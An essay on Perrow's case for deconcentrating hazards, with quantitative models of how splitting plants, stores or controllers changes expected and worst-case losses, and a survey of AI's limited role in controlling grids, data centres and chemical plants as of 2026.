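# Reducing concentrations of energy, people and control in infrastructure run with AI

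## Perrow's case for smaller targets

In the study of disasters, deconcentration means reducing how much energy, how many people or how much control society can lose in one event. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist at Yale, made a well-known case for it in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007). His earlier book, *Normal Accidents* (1984), explained why some accidents in complex technology will happen however hard people try to prevent them. *The Next Catastrophe* argued that if nobody can stop every accident, storm or attack, society should limit how much damage each one can do. Perrow called this shrinking the targets, and his targets included chemical stores, cities on flood plains and the companies that run power grids and computer networks. The question of concentration now arises for AI too, because one AI system can set or recommend the actions of many plants or devices at once, even if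 they are far apart.

### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a US government commission asked him to help investigate one, IEEE Spectrum reported in 2006. A reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had partly melted down on 28 March 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at about four in the morning. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. The control room instruments indicated that it was shut, so the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam.

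No instrument measured the water level over the reactor core. The staff inferred it from the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was high. They feared that the tank would fill, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. The release of radiation was small. About two million people nearby received an average dose of roughly 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

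A presidential commission put most of the blame for the Three Mile Island accident on the operators. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), thought this unfair because they had to decide about the cooling water before anyone could know which decision was wrong. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same choice in 1977 without a serious accident, when their reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity. After Three Mile Island, the manufacturer told operators to keep the water flowing. Within months that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the manufacturer went back to something close to its earlier instruction.

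Perrow called Three Mile Island a normal accident, meaning one in which several small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw and then spread, even though everyone is trying to operate safely. He called such accidents normal because the design makes them possible, although they are rare. In his encyclopaedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (around 2001), Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. The operators could easily have handled any one of them if it had occurred alone.

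Two properties make a system prone to this. Interactive complexity means its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see or understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is more interactively complex than an assembly line, where a fault in the middle does not interact with a fault at the end. Tight coupling means a failure in one part quickly affects others, leaving little slack or time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failure even when they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

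Perrow distinguished complexity and tight coupling from a third property, which he called catastrophic potential. This is the capacity to kill hundreds of people at once or to contaminate large areas of land. A system can be complex and tightly coupled and still do little harm when it fails.

Three Mile Island, though famous, does not fit the definition neatly. Perrow concedes in the encyclopaedia entry that people in the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, and his 1981 article mentions three auxiliary pumps that the plant had left out of service for two weeks in violation of federal regulations. He replies that an accident was bound to happen eventually even with better management. One badly run plant can illustrate this claim about the design but hardly prove it.

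### From diagnosis to remedy

Perrow first used the theory to argue that society should abandon a short list of technologies with very high catastrophic potential, scale them back sharply, or redesign them with simpler interactions and looser coupling. *The Next Catastrophe* covers much more, including floods, hurricanes and terrorist attacks, where interactive complexity may have little to do with the damage. Its argument rests on the failings of the institutions that are supposed to protect people.

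Perrow sorts those failings into three groups, which the sociologist Kathleen Tierney describes in her review for The American Prospect. Organisations fail when staff do their jobs badly, or follow everyday rules in an emergency. Executives fail by making bad decisions. Regulators fail when the industries they oversee capture them, or when they do not enforce existing rules. Perrow would like to see all three reformed but expects little from reform. He therefore proposes "reducing the damage that organizations can do by reducing their size" (quoted in a review in American Scientist, 2008).

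Perrow wants governments to keep preventing disasters, limiting the damage and responding afterwards, and he says that all three deserve vigorous effort. But he thinks each can achieve only a limited amount. Fire and ambulance services lack money, authorities often do not enforce building codes, and evacuation plans turn out to be unrealistic. Prevention gets the most attention, which he suggests may be because companies can make money selling alarms and sensors. Good agencies can also deteriorate. He regards the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the main US disaster agency, as a model organisation in the mid-1990s and a dysfunctional one after 2001. A smaller store of poison gas limits the harm even in years when the people in charge are careless.

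The encyclopaedia entry already explains why size matters. In 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Hundreds of plants with similar potential had existed for decades, and Perrow asked why there had been only one Bhopal. He answered that a catastrophe needs several conditions together: a large quantity of toxic or explosive material, the wrong wind or a spark, people living close by without warning, and a weak emergency response. The US government counted 17 releases in twenty years that had Bhopal's potential but lacked the other conditions. Perrow wants to reduce the quantity of material and the number of people living nearby, because these can be controlled and the wind cannot. These reductions may not make the accident itself any less likely.

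Perrow's proposals for rail freight differ from ordinary protection. Stockton (2007), in *Book Review*, compared them with the US government's security plan. The government proposed storing wagons carrying toxic chemicals in secure areas, moving them faster, and leaving fewer loaded wagons unattended. Perrow would send the trains around the big cities and put less in each shipment.

### Energy, people and power

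Perrow traces vulnerability to three kinds of concentration. Concentrations of energy include explosive and toxic substances, dry or diseased woodland that can burn, and the water behind dams. Concentrations of population are dangerous in risky places, and more so where hazardous materials are stored among homes. Concentrations of economic and political power include the electricity industry, beef and milk production, and the internet, where many computers run Microsoft Windows and so share its faults.

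Perrow's figures for the worst cases are uncertain. His standard example of concentrated energy is a ninety-ton rail tank car of chlorine. In the book, he writes that a release in a city would endanger up to seven million people. In a column drawn from the book and printed in Communications of the ACM in July 2007, he gives the number as one million and attributes it to official estimates.

Perrow thinks concentrated power matters most because it permits the concentrations of energy and people. Large companies use political influence to loosen the rules, which lets them build bigger plants and store more hazardous material, generally where many people live. Stockton notes that Perrow found successful industry lobbying in every sector he studied, which is why the book recommends changes to campaign finance.

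Perrow illustrates the sequence with the airlines, which he calls a minor case. Deregulation under President Carter at first brought more airlines and lower fares. From the 1990s, with weaker antitrust enforcement, the industry concentrated again, and the remaining companies routed passengers through a few hub airports in ever larger aircraft. A computer breakdown or a false alarm at a major hub can now paralyse whole sections of the country. The example shows that concentration can extend the reach of a small failure even when no dangerous substance is involved.

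Perrow's claim that concentrated power permits the other concentrations is harder to accept for population than for chlorine. He writes that people moved towards the water because insurance was subsidised, federal money paid for rebuilding, and local policies favoured growth. Tierney identifies the interests behind such policies as landowners, developers and the real estate lobby. Their influence is a form of political power, but a merger between two electricity companies has little to do with a new house behind a levee.

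New Orleans is Perrow's main example of a population that could have been smaller. About 450,000 people lived there before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Perrow argues that a city one-third that size, rebuilt on the higher ground, could still be one of the biggest ports in the United States. It would need fewer levees, engineers could make those levees safer, and the authorities could evacuate the city far more easily. His argument depends on separating the port, which has to be there, from the much larger settlement that had grown up around it.

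Instead, Perrow writes in the column, nature deconcentrated New Orleans at great human cost. By Tierney's figures, Katrina killed more than 1,800 people and caused over $120 billion in direct losses across an area the size of Great Britain. For Miami, which Hurricane Andrew barely missed in 1992, Perrow proposes the gentler approach of charging homeowners the real price of insurance and letting the city shrink. The American Scientist reviewer objected that thinning out a population only transfers the risk to other places or times. In his review *Risky business* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2007), Lewis Branscomb accepted the aim but found little hope in the book of achieving it unless residents organise against the developers.

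### Where smaller targets do not help

Perrow acknowledges that smaller targets would not help against every hazard. He lists dams among the concentrations of energy but says society can do little about them. People are unlikely to stop settling in earthquake zones, and nobody can avoid tsunamis, volcanoes or asteroids. Epidemics reach small towns too, and biological and radiological weapons can spread harm so widely that the size of the target is irrelevant. Tornadoes are another exception, and the only one he considers common. He does expect large gains against wind, flood, fire, industrial accidents and attacks on big installations.

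Nuclear power was a harder case for Perrow, and his position on it shifted. In 2006 he told IEEE Spectrum that plants could be safer than he had once thought and that he had grown more afraid of global warming. A year later, in the Communications of the ACM column, he called the 103 American reactors potential agents of mass destruction within fifty miles of half the population. He wrote that nobody could downsize or disperse them, but that antitrust action could break up the companies, weaken their political influence and so make stricter regulation possible.

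In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, described nuclear plants as holding the most fearful concentrations of hazardous material anywhere. In an article for Fortune China that spring, he argued that spacing the reactors apart would have greatly reduced the danger at modest cost. Builders can therefore spread out new reactors, even if owners cannot shrink existing plants. For existing plants, Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, repeated his 1984 conclusion that society should abandon them.

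Perrow's 2012 essay also changed his argument by conceding that neither Fukushima nor Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986, was a normal accident. In an article of November 2011 he had still presented Fukushima as the kind of cascade that complex, tightly coupled systems will inevitably suffer. A normal accident requires that everyone tries very hard to play safe, but Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, had just acknowledged that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. Perrow said complexity and coupling made the accident worse but did not cause it. The encyclopaedia entry had already said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the oil tanker Exxon Valdez were not normal accidents either.

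That leaves few famous disasters for the theory to explain. Smaller targets would still help, because a smaller stock of fuel or gas does less harm whether it escapes through an unforeseeable interaction or through neglect. But the case for them now rests mainly on expecting managers and regulators to keep failing, which is open to dispute in a way that the inevitability of a normal accident was not. A rival school, High Reliability Theory, holds that training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level can keep dangerous systems safe. If this is true of an industry, the case for shrinking its plants is weaker.

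### Modules, networks and who decides

Perrow wants to change the structure of systems as well as their size. He prefers modular systems, whose units can fail without bringing down their neighbours, to vertically integrated systems, in which one organisation or process ties every stage to the next. He took the contrast from the social scientist Herbert Simon. Integration favours speed and efficiency. Designers of modular systems assume that some part will fail, through a bad component or a mistaken operator, and keep the failure where it began. Engineers can also test each module without testing the whole system.

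Perrow's historical example is the American textile industry of the nineteenth century. The New England mills belonged to large, integrated companies that owned the surrounding towns and the water that drove the machines. They were efficient and profitable, but vulnerable to downturns, fires and floods. Around Philadelphia, an industry of equal size consisted of small family firms making more expensive cloth. When one firm ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby. Both regions eventually declined under foreign competition and cheaper southern labour, so the comparison shows only that small firms could compete with large ones for decades.

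Perrow uses "module" for both a section of a machine and a firm in an economy. He believes the two kinds of modularity occur together, with independent producers spreading wealth and power and modular systems making accidents less likely to cascade. But one can exist without the other, since a single company can own a thousand well-separated plants, and several companies can depend on one pipeline.

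Perrow noticed early on a problem of control that he never solved. Tightly coupled systems need central decisions, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. Interactively complex systems need local decisions, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of several small, odd failures at once. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide them. He found that risky systems usually centralised too much, and he saw no clear solution except massive redesign, which would make them less efficient.

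Yet in *The Next Catastrophe* Perrow writes that deconcentrating the electricity industry would uncouple the vulnerabilities and "barely decrease efficiency." He regards the power grid and the internet as naturally decentralised, adaptive networks that consolidation is spoiling. He blames the industry's concentration for the poor management that let sagging lines touch trees in Ohio in 2003 and black out the Northeast. The encyclopaedia entry is more guarded. It recommends downsizing "at some cost to efficiency" and notes that American utilities scaled up a small naval reactor design to gain economies of scale, the fall in cost per unit of output as a plant grows. How attractive deconcentration is, for grids and for other systems, depends heavily on how much efficiency would be lost.

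The effect of dispersal also depends on what is divided. Dispersing equipment means building many small generators, stores or data centres instead of a few large ones. Dispersing control means giving them separate operators, controllers or software. Suppose a thousand households each keep a battery in the garage, and one company's AI system decides when all of them charge. A fire in one garage disables one battery, but a faulty command from the company can disable all thousand.

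## How splitting a target changes expected and worst-case losses

Whether many small batteries, tanks or power plants are safer than one large one depends mainly on how fast damage grows with the size of a unit, how often units of each size fail, and how often they fail together. Perrow and his critics disagree about all three.

### Expected loss

Suppose a site has a total size S, measured in something dangerous or valuable such as tonnes of chlorine or megawatts of generating capacity. In any year, the site fails completely with probability p. A unit of size s that fails causes damage k·s^a, where k is a constant that converts size into deaths or money, and a, the damage exponent, sets how fast damage grows with size. Doubling the size doubles the damage when a = 1 and more than doubles it when a is above 1.

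The undivided site causes damage k·S^a with probability p, so its expected loss, meaning its average loss per year over the long run, is p·k·S^a. If S is split into N equal units, far enough apart that a failure in one cannot reach another, each unit has an expected loss of p·k·(S/N)^a. The total is N·p·k·(S/N)^a, which simplifies to p·k·S^a·N^(1−a), or N^(1−a) times the undivided site's expected loss.

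With four units and a = 1, the expected loss stays the same, because there are four times as many failures and each does a quarter of the damage. At a = 1.5, each failure does an eighth of the original damage, so the expected loss halves. At a = 0.8, each failure still does about a third of the original damage, so the expected loss rises by about 32 per cent. Splitting the target into more units makes these changes larger.

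| Damage exponent a | Expected loss with 4 units (undivided site = 1) | With 10 units | With 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

There is reason to expect an exponent above 1 in many cases. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012) observes that a large stone hurts more than the same weight in pebbles. If the harm from a fall were proportional to its height, everybody would already have died from the accumulated harm of small jumps. Infrastructure with some slack behaves the same way. A power grid can cover the loss of a small plant from its reserves, and a hospital can treat ten burned people far better than a thousand.

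Explosions are an exception. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy released, so the damaged area grows roughly with the energy to the power of two-thirds. If people live evenly across the land, a is about 0.67. Splitting one explosive store into four, each as likely to blow up as the original, would then raise the expected number of people in the damaged area by 59 per cent. Perrow argues that society should break up concentrations of explosives, but to reduce the average harm, it would also have to put the smaller stores where few people live, make them less likely to explode, or keep less explosive in total.

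### The chance of losing everything at once

Even at a = 1, splitting changes how the losses are distributed. Suppose p = 0.01 and losing the whole site counts as a loss of 100. The undivided site has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing 100. Four units that fail independently have about a 3.9 per cent chance of losing 25, a 0.06 per cent chance of losing 50, and one chance in a hundred million of losing all 100. The expected loss is 1 in both cases, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely yearly losses vary, falls from about 10 to about 5. A town that could recover from losing 25 but not 100 has a good reason to split the site.

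In exchange, the town will suffer some loss more often, in about 3.9 per cent of years instead of 1 per cent. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, proves more generally that spreading exposure over several independent risks always raises the chance of exceeding very small loss thresholds. For some kinds of loss, it raises the chance of exceeding every threshold, so even the worst outcomes become more likely. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, had already proved the second result for Pareto distributions with an infinite mean.

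In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x^α. When α is 1 or less, extreme losses are so common that the average has no finite value, and the average of recorded losses tends to keep rising as more are recorded. If a target is split into N units that each carry 1/N of the exposure, one unit alone needs an event N times as severe to push the total loss over a high threshold, and the chance of that is lower by a factor of N^α. But any of the N units might suffer such an event, so the chance of passing the threshold changes by a factor of roughly N^(1−α). With four units and α = 0.5, the chance doubles.

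Vincent notes that researchers have modelled losses from nuclear accidents, cyberattacks and pandemics with infinite-mean distributions. The sizes of blackouts also have a heavy tail. But real losses have a ceiling. A tank of chlorine cannot kill more people than its gas can reach, so its average loss is finite. Vincent restates the classical result that, when the average is finite, spreading exposure keeps the mean the same and reduces the variability. Losses may still become more likely to exceed some thresholds well below the ceiling.

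Harms that spread by themselves are a bigger problem for deconcentration. A computer worm may do as much damage starting in a small office as in a large one. The damage exponent is then close to zero, so splitting one site into four, each as likely to start an outbreak as the original, nearly quadruples the expected loss.

### Large organisations that rarely fail

So far we have assumed that a small unit is as likely to fail as a large one. If a small unit fails with probability q and the large one with probability p, splitting lowers the expected loss only when N·q·k·(S/N)^a is less than p·k·S^a, which simplifies to q/p < N^(a−1). With a = 1.5, small units can fail up to twice as often as the large one before the advantage disappears if there are four of them, and up to ten times as often if there are a hundred. At a = 1, splitting lowers the expected loss only if a small unit is less likely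 to fail than the large one.

High Reliability Theory is directly relevant to this ratio. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin were among the researchers who studied organisations that had run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. Roe and Schulman's *Reliability and Risk* lists the early cases as a nuclear aircraft carrier, a nuclear power plant and an air traffic control centre. The researchers found constant training, clear safety goals, staff who treated small faults as warnings, and front-line workers with the authority to act quickly. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019), describes the theory as holding that well-designed organisations can compensate for familiar human weaknesses, so it does not require people to be perfectly rational.

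Many of these practices cost money, and a large plant can more easily pay for simulators and a full-time safety staff. Suppose good management holds the large plant's yearly failure probability at 0.001, while each of four small plants fails with probability 0.01. At a = 1.5, splitting makes the expected loss five times as high. It would lower the expected loss only with more than a hundred small plants. This is a strong argument against Perrow for average losses but a weaker one for the worst case, because the large plant has a one in a thousand chance of losing everything each year, compared with one in a hundred million for four independent small plants.

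*Big is Fragile* (2016) proposes the opposite, that as a system grows, the shock needed to break it becomes disproportionately small relative to its size. One of its comparisons is between elephants and smaller animals, which is weak evidence about power stations. If the proposal is true of a given technology, large units fail more often and splitting helps even at a = 1.

Sagan doubted that good management could keep p low enough. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he searched declassified archives on American nuclear weapons, whose safety record looked excellent, and found many close calls. Back-up systems, strict discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe, partly because political manoeuvring and cover-ups had limited what the military learned from its mistakes. Sagan granted that the organisations had done better than anyone should have expected, and blamed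 "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetence.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), give more weight to the accident record. Perrow had classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years, and commercial aircraft crashed very rarely. Mining, which he rated more loosely coupled, has historically been very dangerous.

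A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, though. Sixty years without an accident is consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly accident probability of almost 5 per cent. Showing that p is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 accident-free years. No single installation can run that long, but a thousand similar small units could accumulate that many years of operation in three years if they fail independently. For a large, unique system, near misses like those Sagan found are therefore some of the best evidence available.

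Perrow argued that good management might lower p in a complex, tightly coupled system but could not bring it to zero, and that back-up equipment adds parts that can interact in new ways. Leveson and colleagues agree with him about back-ups but answer that engineers have better and usually cheaper ways to make a system safer, such as removing the hazard.

They also reinterpret air traffic control, one of the high-reliability school's favourite examples. In their account it is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors with few, carefully controlled handovers, and aircraft are kept far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. So the kind of structure Perrow recommends accounts for part of the low accident rate that the school credits to good organisation. Because the school emphasises front-line authority, its findings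 give little support to centralising decisions, even where they favour large organisations.

The formula treats a unit as either working or failed, which leaves out part of what skilled staff do. Roe and Schulman describe several conditions between working and failed, and after failure, including disruption, restoration and recovery. Operators lower p when they restore a disrupted system before it fails, and they lower k when they speed up recovery. Both p and k may be higher at a small site with nobody on duty.

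### Failures that strike every unit together

The very small chances of total loss given above assume that units fail independently. For ten units with p = 0.01, the chance of losing all ten in one year would then be 0.01^10, or 10^−20. In practice, a single flood, bad batch of valves or software defect can disable many units, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The common-cause share, β, is the fraction of a unit's failures that strike all similar units together.

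With β = 0.1, a unit's yearly failure probability of 0.01 splits into 0.009 for failures of its own and 0.001 for failures it shares with the others. Any shared failure takes out all ten units, and the chance that all ten fail separately in the same year is negligible. The yearly probability of losing everything is therefore about 0.001, or once in a thousand years on average. This probability is 10^17 times the probability for independent units.

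Adding more units does not lower this number: a hundred units with the same β still have about one chance in a thousand of failing together. The undivided site had one chance in a hundred, so splitting it has made total loss ten times rarer. In general, splitting can make total loss at most 1/β times rarer. Once there are ten units, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the chance of total loss far more than building ninety more units.

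Common causes can also raise the expected loss. If the damage from separate units simply adds up, β has no effect on it, since each unit still fails with probability p. But ten tanks that burst in the same flood may do as much harm as one tank ten times the size. The expected loss is then p·k·S^a multiplied by (1−β)·N^(1−a) + β. With a = 1.5 and β = 0.1, four units cut the loss to 55 per cent of the original, compared with 50 per cent if β were zero. A hundred units cut it to 19 per cent instead of 10, and it stays above 10 per cent however many units there are.

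A back-up can also lead people to take more risk. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring seal behind the first, Leveson and colleagues recall, and the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. The people who approved the 1986 launch had relied on the second ring to hold if cold weather made the first fail. Their belief that the two rings were independent helped to cause the accident.

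For the thousand garage batteries, β is close to 0 for an ordinary fire but close to 1 for a faulty command from the company's AI system, however far apart the houses are. The batteries form a single failure domain for such commands, meaning everything that stops working when one particular component, site or program fails. Giving the batteries several controllers would lower β only if the controllers did not make the same mistakes, and how often AI models make the same mistakes has to be measured.

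### Deliberate attack

Attackers choose where to strike, so p is no longer a fixed property of each site. Perrow expected smaller targets to be less attractive to terrorists as well as less damaging to lose. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models this choice as a game between one defender and one attacker. The defender divides protection among several sites without knowing how much the attacker values each. The attacker sees the protection and strikes the one site where the value of success multiplied by its probability is highest.

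In this game, protecting one site raises the chance of an attack on the others. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but costs so much that only owners of buildings with more than 100 storeys install it. Attackers could then target 99-storey buildings instead, and society would gain very little. A site can be too secure if its defences divert attackers to a more valuable target.

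When an attacker will strike one of N similar sites, each has only a 1/N chance of being attacked, but the cost of defending it stays about the same. Beyond some number of sites, it is not worth defending any of them, and Bier calls defending large numbers of individual sites "a hopeless task". Leaving them undefended is less serious than it sounds, because any one site among thousands is unlikely to be attacked. Bier compares one large water system in a capital city with many small ones in country towns. The small systems may be safer partly because attackers care less about them and partly because there are so many.

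If an attacker can strike only once, the expected loss is instead v·k·(S/N)^a, where v is the probability that the attack succeeds. More sites do not bring more attacks, so splitting the target across N sites divides the expected loss by N^a if v stays the same. This is a bigger reduction than for accidents. With four sites and a = 1, the expected loss falls to a quarter.

But v may well rise, because the same defence budget now has to cover four sites. Suppose attacks on a single guarded site succeed 20 per cent of the time, and an attack on any of four unguarded sites always succeeds. Splitting then raises the expected loss per attack from 20 per cent of the total to 25 per cent if a = 1, but lowers it to 12.5 per cent if a = 1.5. Splitting reduces the expected loss as long as v rises by a factor of less than N^a.

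Bier also considers attackers who have something to lose, such as resources they could use elsewhere. They attack only if they expect to gain more than they would lose. If splitting a target reduces the expected gain at every site below that loss, they do not attack. This is the case that best supports Perrow's claim. The reasoning does not hold for attackers who want publicity. Bier's example is the Statue of Liberty, which could be a far more attractive target than the likely deaths and economic damage would suggest.

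The results change when an attacker can strike every site. In *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*, Hausken and Levitin (2008) model an attacker with total resource R and a defender with total resource r, each spreading its resource evenly over N units. The attacker destroys a unit with probability R^m/(R^m + r^m), where m measures how decisively the stronger side tends to win. This probability does not depend on N, because splitting thins attack and defence in the same proportion. If every unit's output is needed, the expected loss of output stays the same when splitting uses none of the defender's resource and rises when it uses some.

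Hausken and Levitin find two exceptions. One is that splitting may change m, for instance because small, scattered units are harder to hit and chance plays a larger part. With R = 3 and r = 2, a fall in m from 2 to 1 lowers the probability of destruction from 69 to 60 per cent. If the defender is stronger than the attacker, the same fall in m raises that probability.

The other solution is spare capacity. If any one of four units can meet the whole demand, an attacker has to destroy all four to interrupt the service. With equal resources on both sides and m = 1, the chance of this is one in sixteen, compared with one in two for a single unit. The defender could spend about 80 per cent of its budget on separating the units and still face a lower chance of interruption than with a single unit. This holds only if the four contests are independent, so a stolen password that opened all four units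 would remove the advantage.

Dividing ownership can also distort spending on security. In Bier's model, separate owners spend too much because part of each owner's spending goes to diverting attackers to somebody else. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) kept this result in the published version of the model, where the defender does better by allocating protection centrally. In computer security, however, one company's protection can stop a virus before it reaches others, so separate owners may spend too little. Some defences avoid the problem of thin coverage. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes spending on intelligence and border defence, which protects all sites at once if it succeeds. A country with thousands of small targets has more reason to rely on such measures than on guards at each site.

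### Does lower density only move the risk?

When a = 1 and p and k are unchanged, the American Scientist reviewer was exactly right that lower density only transfers the expected loss. Each of four towns now has a quarter of the expected loss that one town had before. Losses also become smaller and more frequent, since people who would have lost everything once a century on average now lose a quarter of it about every twenty-five years. Splitting increases the total expected loss when a is below 1 and reduces it when a is above 1. In the latter case, the reviewer's objection fails unless the small units are much less reliable.

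Much of what Perrow proposes would change other parts of the formula. When people in New Orleans move from low ground to higher ground, they are less likely to be flooded, so p falls for them without rising for anyone else. In his Communications of the ACM column, Perrow describes an oil company that failed to secure its storage tanks before Hurricane Katrina, leaving 18,000 homes uninhabitable. He asks whether the tanks had to be in a residential area. The same tanks in a remote place would have leaked just as often but harmed far fewer people, so k would have been lower.

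Keeping less of a dangerous substance lowers S. Halving the stock cuts the expected loss to 35 per cent of its former level at a = 1.5, and to 57 per cent even at a = 0.8. Unless somebody else now stores the other half, this reduces the total risk instead of just moving it.

The reviewer's point about economic transfers is stronger. The formula leaves out the extra cost of building and running small units, which customers or taxpayers pay. Homeowners who leave Miami because insurance has become expensive also lose, though less than if a hurricane had destroyed the house.

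The reviewer's deeper complaint was that Perrow ignored why people and businesses concentrate. If those reasons persist, S will grow back. Bier reports an argument by Keohane and Zeckhauser that government protection makes a city safer and so attracts more people. In the extreme case, everyone faces the same expected harm as before. Levees can have this effect on a flood plain. Perrow's proposal to charge the real price of insurance does act on people's reasons for settling there, but it works only while governments resist pressure to restore the subsidies. In the Communications of the ACM column, he notes that the St. Louis area floods repeatedly and still promotes intensive settlement on its flood plains.

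## Why AI control tends towards one large controller, and when splitting it pays

Companies have reasons to run a lot of equipment from one place. AI strengthens some of those reasons, because a company that has paid for one working AI controller can copy it at very little cost. But so far, AI advises the people who run infrastructure much more often than it replaces them.

### What AI controls in late 2026

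A program that moves valves can do harm before anybody has looked at its decisions, while a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand affects the grid only when somebody acts on it.

Nearly all the documented uses of AI on power grids are forecasts and advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes software that gives control-room staff recommendations so that they can decide faster. ERCOT is also working with MIT on machine learning for planning new connections to the grid, according to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026). The US Department of Energy is paying for tools to support grid operators in real time, as Larson reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

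Utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it had acted. *Market Insight*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, describes fast growth in the use of AI for forecasting and planning but little autonomous control in real time.

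Regulators are still finding out which AI systems utilities use. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission voted to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, including the type of model they use. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) calls this one of the first requirements of its kind in the country. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses, none of which involves operating the grid.

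By 2018 Google was using centralised AI control, with one system in its cloud directly controlling the cooling of several of its data centres (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted combination to the data centre. A local control system checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out, and staff could return to the ordinary rules at any time.

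Most of the industry is more cautious. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked data-centre operators what they would allow a properly trained AI system to do. Of the 613 who answered, 71 per cent would let it analyse sensor data or rank alarms. Only 31 per cent would let it choose settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed ranges, and 16 per cent would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. These figures measure trust, and the share of operators who have handed over control may well be lower.

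At a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every fifteen minutes. In January 2022 an AI controller took over the valves, having learned by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that AI has now run the column for more than four years, and that in the first year it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control. The same algorithm controls the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), which supplied both systems, reports initial savings there of 10 to 15 per cent in both steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases.

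Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global article, so both success stories come from interested parties. Each controller controls only part of one plant, which is very different from centralised AI control. A defect in the shared algorithm could still affect both controllers.

### Large plants and shared reserves

Companies were concentrating their equipment long before AI, to gain economies of scale. Chemical engineers often estimate that the cost of a plant grows with its size to the power 0.6, which they call the six-tenths rule. Cost grows more slowly than size partly because the cost of a tank depends mostly on the area of its wall. A tank with twice the volume needs only about 59 per cent more steel if the wall is no thicker. A larger plant also needs fewer staff per tonne of product.

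Under this rule, N plants of size S/N cost N^0.4 times as much as one plant of size S, so four plants cost about 1.74 times as much as one, and ten cost about 2.5 times as much. With a damage exponent of 1.5, using four plants instead of one would halve the expected loss from accidents but add 74 per cent to the cost of equipment. The extra spending would not be worthwhile for a bakery, but it might be for a plant that holds a large amount of chlorine.

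The six-tenths rule is a rough average, and it leaves out the savings from mass production. Four small plants would cost the same as one large plant of equal total capacity if each became 43 per cent cheaper. Solar panels have become roughly a fifth cheaper each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, two and a half doublings would be enough.

The advantage of size looks smaller in data centres. Donnellan and colleagues report that sites draw on average 1.52 units of power for every unit that reaches the computers, while the respondents' largest sites draw 1.45. For each unit that reaches the computers, the largest sites therefore use about 13 per cent less power on cooling and other overheads, partly because they are newer.

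Grid operators also save by sharing reserves, the spare capacity they keep for hours when demand exceeds the forecast. Suppose sixteen areas each have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, and each keeps three times that in reserve, for a total of 4,800 megawatts. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of areas. For all sixteen it is 400 megawatts, so a shared reserve of 1,200 megawatts, a quarter of the separate total, gives the same protection.

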